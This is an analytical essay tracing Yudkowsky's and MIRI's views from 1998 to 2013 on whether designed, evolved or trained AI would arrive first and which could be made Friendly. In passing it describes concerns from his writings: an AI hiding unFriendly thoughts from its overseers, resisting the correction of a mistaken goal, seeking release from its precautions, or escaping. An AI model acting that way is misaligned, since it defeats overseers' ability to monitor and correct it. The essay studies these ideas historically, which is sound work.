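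He had a theory to go with it, which he called navigation. He wrote that futurists try to predict the future, while a navigator chooses between possible futures. In his example, one action leads to a war fought with nanotechnology with probability 0.3 and to the Singularity with probability 0.5. Another leads to the war with probability 0.2 and to the Singularity with probability 0.45. If S is the value of the Singularity, W is the harm from the war, and we ignore everything else, the first action is worth 0.5S − 0.3W and the second 0.45S − 0.2W. The second is better whenever W is more than half of S, even though it makes the Singularity less likely. A navigator's recommendation is therefore a poor guide to what he expects to happen.

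But the probabilities in the example are forecasts, and navigating requires some. Yudkowsky's main forecasts were dates in "CRNS time", which stands for "current rate, no Singularity". A CRNS date is when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, nobody made a special effort, and no other technology on the list arrived first to speed it up. His middle estimate for nanotechnology had been 2012, with a 95% chance of a date between 2002 and 2020, but recent news had moved the middle to 2010 or earlier. For the other technologies he gave only single best guesses, including 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading.

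He set this target because he expected nanotechnology to arrive about ten years before AI and lead to a war that might kill everyone. AI therefore had to arrive ten years early. He thought this was possible because AI required little investment and was relatively easy to speed up, whereas uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up.

The 2020 date is a forecast of when AI would come, not what kind it would be. It fits a little awkwardly with the idea that only his sort of design could work. The date assumes no special effort, so it depends on the AI researchers of the day, whose field he described in the same document as crippled by the ideologies of the 1950s. He didn't say whether he expected them to succeed with worse methods or to adopt better ones.

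He also didn't expect the world to reach 2020 undisturbed. His projection of the future without intervention "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". Given this belief, he could assign a high probability to designed AI coming first only if he was also very confident that the intervention would succeed. He could still believe that if anyone did build a general AI, it would be a designed one.

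### How much design, and how much hardware

The Plan contains some support for that conditional belief. Yudkowsky wrote that creating a seed AI takes "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design". He denied that a few simple principles would be enough, even with a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. People made the leading systems of 2026 with roughly a simple training rule, a lot of hardware and a lot of data, so if he meant every possible AI, he was clearly saying that such systems would not work.

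It is less clear that he was. The sentence is about what it takes to create a *seed* AI, which is designed by definition. He was criticising the founders of the field, who in his view had adopted theories that promised success on computers weaker than a modern pocket calculator. His criticism applied to hand-written programs as much as to neural networks. The passage is easy to overstate in either direction, so it is best scored as both advice about seed AI and a claim about all AI.

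Elsewhere in the Plan he was less guarded. While discussing how a remnant of humanity might survive a war by living in space stations, he wrote that "given enough time, someone will code an AI". This is a confident prediction about the world, but it is weak evidence that he expected designed AI to come first. "Code" was his everyday word for making an AI, and his point was that the survivors would get another chance.

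He also gave hardware a larger role than his denial suggests. If nanotechnology came first, it would bring enormously powerful computers with it, and he proposed designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance to run on them. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities. His model was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky believed it had examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, and joked that it was therefore about a billionth as smart. He didn't know whether brute force could reach human intelligence, but thought our evolutionary history made it "worth a shot".

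This fallback suggests he thought computing power could at least sometimes replace insight, but it still involved design. Although the brute-force AI would rely more on hardware, people would still write it and plan its architecture, and it would still need the potential to understand what it needed to improve in itself.

### Whether safety was the reason

The defence that Yudkowsky meant only that *safe* AI must be designed is weak for the texts of 1998 to 2000, because he was then arguing that the world couldn't wait for the best kind of Singularity. In the Plan, he wrote of which kind we get, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all." If he wasn't picky about that, it is hard to see how he could have preferred design for its safety.

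In that part of the Plan, he was comparing AI with uploading, not designed AI with trained AI. He could also have thought one option safer and still believed there was no time to insist on it. So the remark alone shows that safety didn't decide the matter for him, but it doesn't show that he thought the options equally safe.

Other passages suggest that Yudkowsky saw very little safety reason to design AI. In the Plan, he doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind "started out as a baby human or a baby AI". In March 1999 he wrote that he would do nothing irrevocable without enough superintelligence to have reached the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with". He did mention that a mature superintelligence might depend on its starting point, but he worried more about an early one running amok. If minds of every origin end up with the same values once they are intelligent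 enough, there is no reason to think that only a designed one can be Friendly.

He also wasn't much afraid of other people's AIs. He wrote in the Plan that he could publish his ideas without worrying about crippled copies, because anyone bright enough to build part of his AI without his help was "bright enough to do their own navigation". This would hardly have reassured someone who believed that a careless builder might succeed in making a mind he didn't understand.

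The best evidence on the other side is a passage about goals that Yudkowsky had written for *Coding a Transhuman AI* but not yet published when he quoted it on the list on 25 March 1999. He wrote that an AI would be considerably more trustworthy than a human but would still make mistakes, and he listed precautions that its programmers should give it as knowledge. One was that a human should look over any change to the goal system, because a small error there can grow: once the AI has the wrong goal, it won't want to change it back. Another was that the AI should keep all these precautions for as long as it could and not look for conditions that would release it from them.

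This is a serious safety concern, and it resembles the problem that Yudkowsky later made central to Friendly AI. He didn't conclude in the passage that addressing it requires a designed AI, though that seems to follow, since a programmer can't simply write an item of knowledge into a mind whose workings nobody understands. He had already decided how to build his AI and was explaining how to make it safer. He also expected the precautions to disappear once the AI became superintelligent, because the reasons for them would no longer hold, whereas he later wanted Friendliness to last.

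The Plan also treats safety as a feature that the programmers add at a certain stage. He wanted a "safe" and fairly complete goal system in the third version of his AI, because by then there would be a real possibility that it would take off.

Billy Brown, who had read *Coding a Transhuman AI*, did argue on safety grounds for a different kind of AI. He called building a seed AI "*extremely* dangerous" and proposed instead a powerful tool with a single goal, no self-awareness and no ability to enhance itself. But this tool would also be a designed AI. Neither his proposal nor the precautions of 1999 includes the claim that a trained or evolved AI could not be made safe.

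MIRI's own history fits this reading, since it dates Yudkowsky's recognition of the alignment problem to no earlier than 2000. The account was written later, but it is not flattering, because it describes the institute's founder setting out to build a superintelligence before he had seen the main difficulty. *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, discussed safety at length and returned to directed evolution. Yudkowsky's 1998 remark to Charpentier that thought had to be programmed by hand was about how to get a machine to think.

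## Creating Friendly AI and its companion papers, 2001 to 2002

By 2001 Yudkowsky still thought design was the better way to make a machine think, and he now also thought an evolved mind would be harder to make Friendly. *Creating Friendly AI* gives both reasons for preferring design, sometimes in the same paragraph, and mixes them with predictions. He expected a designed AI to come first if rival projects had no more computing power than the designers. He came close to saying that only a designed AI could be Friendly, but he allowed exceptions.

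### Assumptions chosen for safety

Yudkowsky uses a toll bridge to explain how a "conservative" estimate differs from a prediction of the traffic. Someone conservatively estimating revenue assumes that half the expected number of people will drive across, while an engineer conservatively estimating the load assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

Yudkowsky wanted the designers of Friendly AI to think like the engineer. A conservative forecaster would assume that an AI improves itself over months or years, with human help, and that someone can pull the plug if the first version goes wrong. A conservative designer assumes that it takes weeks or hours, without help, and that the first version has to be right. He also lists assumptions about the AI and its makers, including these:

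| Easier assumption | Assumption to design for |
|---|---|
| People can observe the AI's thinking and know for certain that it is Friendly | The AI's thinking is opaque, and it could probably hide unFriendly thoughts if it tried |
| The AI can't fully rewrite its goals, for example because they sit in neural networks that it can't read | The AI understands its goal system and can change any part of it |
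| There is a single AI | There are many AIs with different goals, and they may be evolving |
| The programmers fully understand the problem | The programmers make fundamental philosophical mistakes |

The right-hand column describes opaque AIs, evolving in populations and built by people who had misunderstood the problem. Yudkowsky chose these assumptions because they are hard to cope with, not because he thought them likely. In one case he stated his own expectation, that people would first develop AI on computers whose processors are all alike. He still considered it fair to demand that Friendliness also survive on irregular hardware prone to radiation errors.

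He wanted designers to prepare for unlikely cases because the stakes were so large. An AI with nanotechnology could affect billions of people, while one that controls traffic could affect only a few million. On a strict calculation, he wrote, a 0.1% chance of the first should count as much as a certainty of the second. He said he didn't follow such arithmetic strictly, but that it made a valid point. So when he tells designers to prepare for something, he may think it has only one chance in a thousand of happening.

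The table puts neural networks on the easier side. Yudkowsky was thinking of networks that the AI itself can't read, which would keep its goals fixed. He lists opacity to the programmers separately, as a problem of an AI that hides its thoughts. His proposed "flight recorder" would address the same problem by logging every input to the AI, so that investigators could later reconstruct its exact state at any instant and search for the moment when it decided to conceal something.

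That makes sense if opacity begins with a deception, but a trained AI is opaque from the start, without having decided anything. Yudkowsky knew that people couldn't read neural networks, and in the same discussion he gives them as an example of unreadable material that one AI might pass to another. But he doesn't consider there what to do about a general AI made almost entirely of such material.

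Some people had proposed letting diverse populations of AIs interact and evolve. Yudkowsky wrote that, whether or not this was the most efficient way to develop AI, it would make Friendliness "substantially more difficult". This is a safety objection that leaves open which method is most efficient, and it does not rule out making evolved AI Friendly.

### The "default" scenario

Yudkowsky then makes a forecast, which he distinguishes from an engineering assumption. He pictures an extremely powerful AI produced by an "ultrarapid takeoff", meaning a very fast rise from modest ability to far beyond the human level. He says he pictures this partly because it is the conservative assumption, but also because "I think it's actually the most likely scenario".

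But "most likely" describes the speed of the takeoff. Design comes up in the next paragraph, where his "default" scenario is a single seed AI, "designed for self-improvement", that becomes superintelligent. His reason is the dynamics of recursive self-improvement. That supports expecting a *single* AI, because the first one to start improving itself would outpace the others. But an evolved AI that learned to rewrite its own code could do the same, so his reason doesn't support expecting a *designed* one.

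Still, he had just said that he was describing what he thought likely, and his scenario includes a designed AI. The passage is therefore a weak forecast that designed AI will come first, since he gives no probability and no argument for that part. It commits him to the view that design is the most likely single route, which could still have a probability of one half or less.

Later in the book he makes a more definite forecast, that humanity's destiny will "very probably" fall into the hands of a self-modifying AI, because that is the easiest path to an intelligence greater than human. But a self-modifying AI need not be a designed one. The forecast would also be right if the first such AI had evolved and then taken over its own improvement.

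### Whether evolution is efficient

The chapter on directed evolution is the best test of what Yudkowsky believed, because he discusses a rival method at length. He begins with efficiency. Suppose that a mind has 1,000 units of computing power to spend on improving itself, and that testing a proposed change costs 10. Yudkowsky compares four ways of spending them:

- one proposal, with 990 units of thought behind it;
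- ten proposals, with 90 units each;
- fifty proposals, with 10 units each;
- a hundred random mutations, with no thought at all.

With n proposals, the thought available for each is 1,000/n − 10. If each proposal independently has a probability p of being an improvement, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Yudkowsky leaves the comparison as a question, but example numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the single well-considered proposal has a 50% chance of being an improvement. Ten proposals do equally well if each has a 6.7% chance, fifty if each has 1.4%, and a hundred random mutations if each has 0.7%. Random mutation therefore does better only if more than about one change in 145 is an improvement, which is a high rate for a complicated program, where most random changes break something.

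Thinking about each mutation first adds relatively little when the test itself takes a lot of resources. Suppose the mind has 1,000 units to spend. If a test takes 1 unit, as it might for a very small piece of code, the mind can try 1,000 random mutations, but only 38 if it spends 25 units of thought on each. If the test involves running a whole AI and takes 100 units, the mind can try ten random mutations, or eight with the same amount of thought on each. Yudkowsky concluded that random mutation might make sense for something the size of a sorting routine, but hardly for anything bigger, and that directed evolution was a tool for "infant AIs" that weren't yet intelligent enough to do better.

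All this assumes that an AI already exists and can do the thinking. It doesn't show how people should build the first one, and there Yudkowsky gives evolution more credit. He says that a billion random changes can often beat a few dozen rounds of human design. He is sure that a billion rounds of human design would win easily, but admits that people don't have the patience for them. A fast computer can carry out a billion mutations, so this comparison favours evolution.

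The calculation also leaves out gradient descent, which is neither a random guess nor a considered proposal, so the argument gives no reason to expect design to beat training.

In his list of frequently asked questions, Yudkowsky answers "Isn't evolution necessary to create AIs?" with "In a word, no." He adds that directed evolution is less efficient and less powerful than self-improvement, and that he doesn't think the institute's project will ever need it. He is comparing methods and describing the institute's plan. He doesn't deny that evolution could succeed, or say which method is likely to succeed first.

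### What selection leaves out

His safety argument starts with an AI that plays chess. Someone copies a basic AI many times, mutates the copies at random, and keeps the ones that play best. Yudkowsky argues that this would destroy everything in the AI that doesn't help it win:

1. A mutation damages some part of the AI that it doesn't need for chess.
2. Nothing detects the damage in advance, because random changes involve no foresight.
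3. The damaged copy plays as well as before, or better, because it no longer spends effort on the missing part.
4. The copy survives, and its descendants inherit the damage.

The AI would also lose goals it didn't need. If it started out wanting to reproduce, and wanted to win only because winners reproduce, the desire to reproduce would eventually disappear, because the desire to win would be enough by itself. Yudkowsky also rejected the popular idea that an evolved AI would automatically want to stay alive. In this tournament, only losing threatens the AI's memory or code, so it would evolve an instinct to protect its pawns but none to protect itself.

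Friendliness can therefore survive selection only if the test measures it, and Yudkowsky doubted that any self-contained test could cover as wide a range of situations as the real world. Part of this worry applies to trained AI, though he didn't say so himself, because gradient descent also improves only what the error measure captures.

He then considered the possibility that he was wrong and evolution was the only way past human ability. In that case, a Friendly AI could run the tournament. It would copy itself a hundred times, breed from the best twelve copies, and check the offspring twice for damage to their Friendliness. The first check would use a tenth of the available computing power and should be enough to catch everything. The second would use all of it. If anything got past the first check, the AI should abandon the tournament as unsafe. He estimated that the second check would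 catch a thousand harmful mutations that the first had missed before one got past both.

He thought undirected evolution was unsafe and saw no way to fix that. He thought directed evolution could perhaps succeed, but at a much greater risk than letting an AI modify itself. He wrote that a very careful project "would probably work out okay" if it started from a complete Friendly design, evolved the AI's components separately, protected its goal system and tested for Friendliness. In a later chapter he calls Friendliness "not too much harder, but still harder" with directed evolution.

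The claim that only a designed AI can be Friendly is therefore stricter than what he wrote, unless "designed" includes an AI that people design and then improve by supervised evolution. That may be a fair use of the word, since his careful project begins with a designed goal system. He wasn't certain even about the chess tournament. He wrote that a superintelligence that came out of it "would probably not be Friendly", and he didn't know what it would be. He also mentioned the chance of "unplanned Friendliness", but only as a last hope for people who were about to die anyway.

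### Which would come first

That last hope involves a large concession, because in 1998 Yudkowsky had written that thought must be programmed by hand. He now thought that a process as simple as the chess tournament might be enough to evolve a superintelligence if it ran on a computer capable of something like 10²⁵ operations per second.

His own figures show roughly how remote this was. In March 2001, he wrote, a single chip could do about 10⁹ operations per second, and its power doubled every couple of years. At that rate, a chip would need 53 doublings, or about a century, to reach 10²⁵. But he also guessed that the Internet might have a billion computers, which together could do 10¹⁸, and he suggested that the world's networked computing power was doubling about every nine months. On those rough figures, it would have needed 23 doublings and reached 10²⁵ in 2018. He imagined running the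 tournament on a nanocomputer, so he seems to have expected nanotechnology to provide the power.

Yudkowsky thought directed evolution was an ineffective way to build an AI, and wrote that, all else being equal, he shouldn't need to worry about an evolved one. But evolution was fashionable among academics, and he thought evolutionary projects might have ten times as much funding and hardware as their nearest rivals. That could make up for having less able researchers.

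He then made the book's clearest statement about which kind of AI would come first. Given equal computing power and all else being equal, a project with a fully worked-out theory "will probably succeed first", but "all else rarely is equal". He therefore predicted that designed AI would probably come first, but only under a condition that he said rarely holds.

Nobody can calculate his overall forecast without knowing how likely he thought the condition was. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave designed AI a 0.8 chance of coming first against rivals with equal resources and a 0.3 chance against rivals with ten times the resources. If he thought equal resources had a probability of 0.5, his overall probability would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so he would expect designed AI to come first. If he gave equal resources a probability of only 0.25, the figure would be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 ×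 0.3 = 0.425, so he would expect a rival to come first.

In his chapter on policy, he pictures the same idea as a line above a row of peaks. The line marks the level of intelligence that researchers need to create an AI. It starts far above human ability and sinks as computers get faster. The peaks represent the best AI projects of the day, and somebody creates an AI when the line touches the highest one.

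If AI is created at the first possible moment, only the most brilliant project can do it, and he hopes that such people would also be able to handle Friendliness. Faster computers reduce the understanding needed to create an AI but not the understanding needed to make it Friendly, so the first eventually falls below the second. Eventually any good hacker can create an AI, and with a global network a million times as powerful as a human brain, one might arise by accident. He gives a similar order when he argues against trying to ban AI. It would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, then of "a lone hacker in a basement", and finally it could arise without anyone in particular creating it.

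The better method therefore depends on the date. Yudkowsky thought design had the advantage while computers were only just powerful enough for AI. Once they were far more powerful, directed evolution would be "equally powerful, or more powerful". Building in Friendliness would then take most of the programmers' effort, so a project that left it out would finish first. He thought humanity might survive such a race among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

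This is a forecast that designed AI will come first if somebody builds an AI early, and a warning that an evolved or accidental AI may come first otherwise. It also explains why he wanted a Friendly AI as soon as possible after computers became powerful enough. If he had been certain that only design could work, he would have had no reason to think that waiting for faster computers raised the danger of an evolved or accidental AI.

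### The two papers on general intelligence

*Creating Friendly AI* relies on *General Intelligence and Seed AI* for its account of how an AI would think. Yudkowsky quotes that paper's plan for an AI beyond human level, whose ultimate purpose was to create a "Transition Guide" that would develop nanotechnology safely and see humanity through the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2001) described the first steps in *Milestones for GISAI*, a message of August 2001. He wrote that the parts of the AI should first work separately and then work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would decide exactly how the thought would go and set up all its machinery in advance, so that nothing about it was spontaneous. This is a very clear example of design, but he was describing his own project, not predicting what others would do.

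*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* contains a sentence that looks more like a forecast. After saying that evolution, an unintelligent process, created human beings, Yudkowsky writes that "AI will be created by the intelligent processes that are humans". The sentence is an unconditional claim about what will happen, but read literally it is also true of trained AI, since people build the networks and run the training. He goes on to discuss "the human designers of an AI", so he evidently had design in mind, but he took it for granted and did not compare it with other ways people might make an AI.

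He argues that human designers are superior to evolution because they can combine parts that are useless without one another. Suppose an eye needs five genes, for the retina, the lens and so on, and each occurs independently in 20% of a population. The chance that an animal has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Because that combination is so unlikely, the eye has to evolve from parts that are already useful for something else. A designer can plan all five and add them together.

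From this he predicted that a successful AI project was "more likely" to begin with a primitive general intelligence and make it more complex, whereas evolution produced very complex animals long before it produced general intelligence. This prediction is about the order in which an AI would acquire its abilities, and it covers successful projects in general, not just his own.

Yudkowsky also criticised AI researchers for "physics envy", the hope that a single simple principle would explain intelligence. He admitted to being biased against the search for such a principle and blamed that search for the field's past failures. He thought intelligence consists of many specialised, interdependent parts. He objected to early enthusiasts' claim that neural networks used the same parallel architecture as the human brain, saying they could at most have claimed an earthworm's. He thought neural networks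 and evolutionary programs had become popular because researchers could use them without first building anything complicated. He said they were "not substitutes for intelligence", though they might help in the early stages of a larger system.

The paper doesn't justify applying that claim to networks of any size. He accepted that networks can learn problems whose solutions they can approach gradually, and he didn't show that general intelligence could never be such a problem. If the claim did apply to all networks, it would imply that a general AI can't be trained, so the first would be designed or evolved. Given his low opinion of evolution, that would come close to predicting that designed AI would come first.

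Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that intelligence is complicated, but they don't rule out a simple process producing it. Evolution is simple and produced the human brain, as he says himself. Training might likewise build a complicated structure that nobody planned. The paper is therefore strong evidence that he thought simple methods were unpromising, but much weaker evidence that he thought they could never work.

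He was also careful about inferring too much from past failures. AI researchers had tried to build minds without senses, and he wrote that "we tried it and it didn't work", but added that the same argument would count against any AI without face recognition or two legs. He considered the failure of early neural networks to produce intelligence no better evidence against later ones. In these pages he argues for design on the basis of what works, without appealing to safety.

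### Estimates of effort and dates

In February 2002 Simon McClenahan, a member of the SL4 mailing list, suggested that Friendliness and self-improvement were separate applications that would run on top of a general AI. Yudkowsky replied that a seed AI was all three together. He guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, self-improvement 10% and Friendliness 10%.

By this estimate, a rival that ignored Friendliness would save a tenth of the work, or one year in a ten-year project with a constant staff. Yudkowsky had made a similar estimate in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. He concluded that differences in funding and talent would probably matter more than the time saved by leaving Friendliness out, unless computing power became so plentiful that evolution took over. If he was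 right, designers had little to gain by neglecting Friendliness, and the greater danger came from people who didn't see the need for it or who used a method that made it hard to include.

Yudkowsky's best-known forecast from this period is that what he called a "final stage AI" would pass human ability between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Ben Garfinkel quotes it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critical review of his record. Garfinkel dates the belief to 2001, "and possibly later", and interprets it as a prediction about what Yudkowsky's own small team would achieve.

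The prediction that Garfinkel quotes states no condition, and the word "probably" shows that Yudkowsky was estimating a date, not just setting a target. But in other remarks from the time, he made the date depend on the plan and its funding. In 2001 he wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur, but had a "target date". He would have liked it to be 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of achieving that with $100 million a year. He said the institute would like to finish in about 2008. The institute had far less money than that. According to Timelines, it ran a fundraiser in the winter of 2005 to 2006 in which the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000.

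The range may have started as a forecast of when the Singularity would come, whatever kind of AI brought it about. Yudkowsky recalled that "a few years back" he would have given 2005 to 2020 for the Singularity. He had widened his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, until an earlier or later Singularity seemed unlikely.

The guess about the final-stage AI is most reasonably read as an estimate for the institute's own project, assuming it went ahead with enough money. On that reading, it shows great confidence in the method but is little evidence about whether designed AI would come first if the money never arrived. If the guess did not depend on funding, it was a forecast that a designed AI would pass human ability by 2020, and the probability Yudkowsky gave to design coming first must have been high. In the 2002 paper, he advised AI researchers to assume that the problem is "always harder and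 deeper than it looks", even after allowing for this rule.

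## Warnings that an AI nobody understands could come first, 2003 to 2013

Late in 2002 Yudkowsky decided that he did not yet know enough to build a seed AI. He became more convinced that the makers of a safe AI had to understand it, but he and his colleagues also wrote more about the danger that somebody would first build an AI nobody understood. By October 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, thought the fastest route to general AI was probably a jumble of machine learning, which is nearly the opposite of predicting that designed AI would come first.

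### Why Yudkowsky stopped in 2002

Yudkowsky described this change of mind six years later in the blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He recalled looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realising what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that the risk he had wanted to take would have killed him and everyone else. He had argued that it was reasonable to go ahead without full knowledge, and he now thought he could argue this only because he didn't know how much he was missing.

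He also stopped comparing himself with his rivals. AI builders often said, as he once had, that if they delayed for safety, less careful projects would beat them. He now answered that even the best project could build an AI that killed everyone. He compared the situation to ground that may contain a landmine. Clever arguments for stepping on a particular spot don't change what is under it, so the only safe policy is to stay put until you know.

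This is stricter than *Creating Friendly AI*, where he thought a very careful project using directed evolution would probably turn out all right. It also requires people to know an AI is Friendly before they run it.

The post is better evidence of Yudkowsky's views in 2008 than in 2002, though he probably wouldn't have invented such an unflattering story. A commenter quoted a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organisations working on enhancing human intelligence. The commenter couldn't tell whether he wrote it before or after he changed his mind, but it shows that by then he was at least interested in routes other than AI.

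Another commenter, whom a later reply addresses as Shane Legg (an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind), objected that making AI Friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on doing the safety work first was unlikely to win. The reply did not dispute this, but said there was no point in arriving sooner with a plan that you did not know would end well.

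Some invented numbers show how both could be right. Suppose that a hurried project has a 50% chance of finishing first and a 5% chance of making its AI Friendly, while a careful one has a 10% chance of finishing first and a 60% chance of making its AI Friendly. If a rival wins, its AI has a 1% chance of being Friendly. The chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.03 with the hurried project and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.069 with the careful one. Being careful more than doubles the chance of a good outcome, even though the careful project has a 90% chance of losing.

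### Neural networks and evolution in the chapter on global risk

Yudkowsky's fullest warning from these years is a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006). The chapter opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The draft cited here dates from August 2006. The final text, which refers to 2007 as the time of writing, appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008).

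Yudkowsky's argument for understanding an AI starts from a theorem that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program even multiplies correctly. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose a design they understand well enough to make a proof about it possible. He argued that anyone who wants to be sure what a powerful AI will do should likewise choose a design that allows such assurance. He suggested that an AI might keep its goals "knowably stable" by proving each change to its own code correct before making it.

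This is a good argument that people can't be *certain* about a program they don't understand. It doesn't show that such a program will be unFriendly, or that they would learn nothing by testing it.

The chapter then describes how people might build an AI without this understanding, a scenario already included in the draft (Yudkowsky 2006). Researchers pile up algorithms that work, much as natural selection piled up useful mutations, until the combination is intelligent. They don't deeply understand how it works, but believe it will be friendly. Yudkowsky called this "one path leading to global catastrophe".

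Near the end of the published chapter, he applied the worry to existing methods, with a different complaint about each:

- Neural networks are opaque. The user has no idea how the network reaches its decisions, and nobody can easily change that.
- Evolutionary programming produces code that does what you ask most of the time, in the circumstances you tested, but that may also do something else. He called it "intrinsically unsuited" to Friendly AI.

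He ruled out both evolution and neural networks because a Friendly AI has to improve itself again and again while keeping exactly the same target. He objected slightly less to neural networks because he thought the problem was partly that the people who developed them were not thinking about Friendliness. In what he called "the nightmare scenario," powerful, publicly available techniques could be combined to produce an unFriendly AI, while building a Friendly one would require redoing thirty years of research.

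He took this danger seriously. He repeated his 2001 warning about faster computers, joking that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He also gave three reasons for assuming that an AI might suddenly become much more intelligent: the assumption was conservative, he thought it was probably true, and it discouraged proposals to build AI "without really understanding it". He would have had little reason to discourage such proposals if he had thought none of them could work.

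It is less clear how likely he thought the danger was. "One path" and "nightmare scenario" describe only a possibility. Elsewhere in the chapter he drew a comparison between alchemy and early researchers' belief that a network trained by backpropagation would be intelligent. He wrote that faster hardware made it "easier", but "thankfully not easy", to succeed at AI and fail at Friendliness. In the same year as the book, he described trying to create an intelligence without understanding intelligence as a common way to fail, according to the summary by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*.

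The chapter also says that "the first AI must be Friendly". Here "must" states what humanity needs in order to survive, not what he expected to happen. He explained that someone had to get Friendly AI right at the first attempt "before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard". The chapter therefore rules out that he was almost certain designed AI would come first, but he may still have thought it more likely than not.

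### Routes to AI in the institute's FAQ

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, written by Muehlhauser and current as of 2013, lists three ways people might program general intelligence into a machine, without favouring any of them. They might imitate the brain, using neural networks or evolutionary algorithms to build dozens of components and joining them. They might start from a mathematical model of perfect intelligence and approximate it. Or they might build a seed AI. The FAQ gives no probabilities, but it reports that Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion, a runaway process of self-improvement, by 2060. In 2001 he had guessed that an AI would pass human ability much sooner, in "2008 or 2010".

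The FAQ also considers whether machine learning could teach a machine morality. Human judges would rate thousands of actions, and the machine would work out the principles behind the ratings and apply them to new cases. Muehlhauser saw three difficulties. People disagree about morality, examples from the present world may not prepare a machine for a world that superintelligence has transformed, and the machine may learn the wrong principle from a coincidence in the examples.

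He illustrated the last difficulty with a possibly apocryphal story about a machine trained to recognise camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks and 50 of trees, and it then correctly classified another 50 of each. But it had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, because the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

Muehlhauser concluded that machine learning was not "an easy solution". He thought a trustworthy design had to model the processes that produce moral judgments, but he didn't say that such a design had to exclude learning.

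In another answer, he wrote that many AI designs have no "slot" for a goal. If people make an AI with neural networks, evolution, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or a copied brain, it will settle on some goal as it improves itself, but that goal "may be very difficult to predict in advance". This is a cautious form of the requirement that safe AI must be designed, since he says that people may be unable to *know* what a trained AI will want, not that it can't be Friendly. He also counts neural networks among the designs that "would generate an intelligence explosion", so he did not think that only a designed AI could get that far.

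### "Some massive kluge of machine learning"

The clearest statement about which kind of AI would come first dates from October 2013, nine months after the Singularity Institute became MIRI. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three sceptics of their strategy: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a young machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a transcript.

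Early in the meeting, Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that still works. He added that people who thought about safety from the beginning would build a very different architecture. He compared this to autopilot software, whose makers need guarantees about its behaviour and so don't choose the architecture that takes the least effort.

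His remark includes the requirement that safe AI be designed, but contradicts the old claim about method. It is also close to a forecast that an opaque AI would come first, since most builders would presumably take the easiest and fastest route.

Yudkowsky said something similar when Karnofsky asked whether, by default, someone was going to build an AI without knowing how it worked and tell it to "optimize world, go". He replied that people would not give that order. They would simply build an AI without understanding it, and sooner or later it would convert everything into paperclips. He thought such an AI could begin as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into an agent with definite goals.

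Yudkowsky still expected self-improvement. When Karnofsky asked whether he thought the practical route to AI was a goal-directed system that helps to build itself, he answered, "Pretty much, yeah." But he no longer assumed that the people who built the initial system would understand it.

The institute also still planned to build Friendly AI itself. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with Friendliness, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it". Karnofsky's earlier critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, had said that whoever developed a theory of Friendliness could use it to build a Friendly AI or pass it on to others. In 2013 Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing results to some random project that was about to destroy the world. Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a small nonprofit could finish before everyone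 else. Yudkowsky said he didn't think in those terms, but looked at the problem and tried to direct resources towards it.

### Which parts of an AI people had to understand

Amodei pointed out that nobody could see exactly how existing perceptual systems classified things, and he doubted that an AI containing one would necessarily be dangerous. He asked at what level the builders had to start thinking about safety. Yudkowsky replied that some parts of a Friendly AI would need rigour, while in others its builders could use almost anything that worked.

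Amodei then gave him a test case. Suppose that in ten or twenty years Google sells a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex, and that it is statistical, like a neural network. Would Yudkowsky put it in a Friendly AI? Yudkowsky said he was "basically happy" to, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood and the system only formed beliefs and did not decide what to do. His answers about other components, according to MIRI's transcript, were less relaxed the closer they came to the AI's control over itself:

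| Component | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| A source of mathematical proofs | Almost anything, unless it is a hostile superintelligence that can escape and destroy the rest of the system |
| A statistical vision system | Basically happy to include it |
| Learned rules for acting in the outside world | A little nervous, but basically fine at the computing power of 2013 |
| A learned system controlling the AI's own thoughts in real time | Considerably more nervous |
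| Rules chosen by trial and error that also govern self-modification | Perhaps usable after another fifty years of research |

Yudkowsky therefore wanted people to understand an AI's goals, how it chose its actions and, above all, how it changed itself, but not necessarily every part of it. He accepted learned components within an architecture that people had designed for Friendliness. He thought you could take useful pieces out of an opaque AI and put them into a Friendly one, but you probably couldn't add Friendliness to the opaque AI as a whole.

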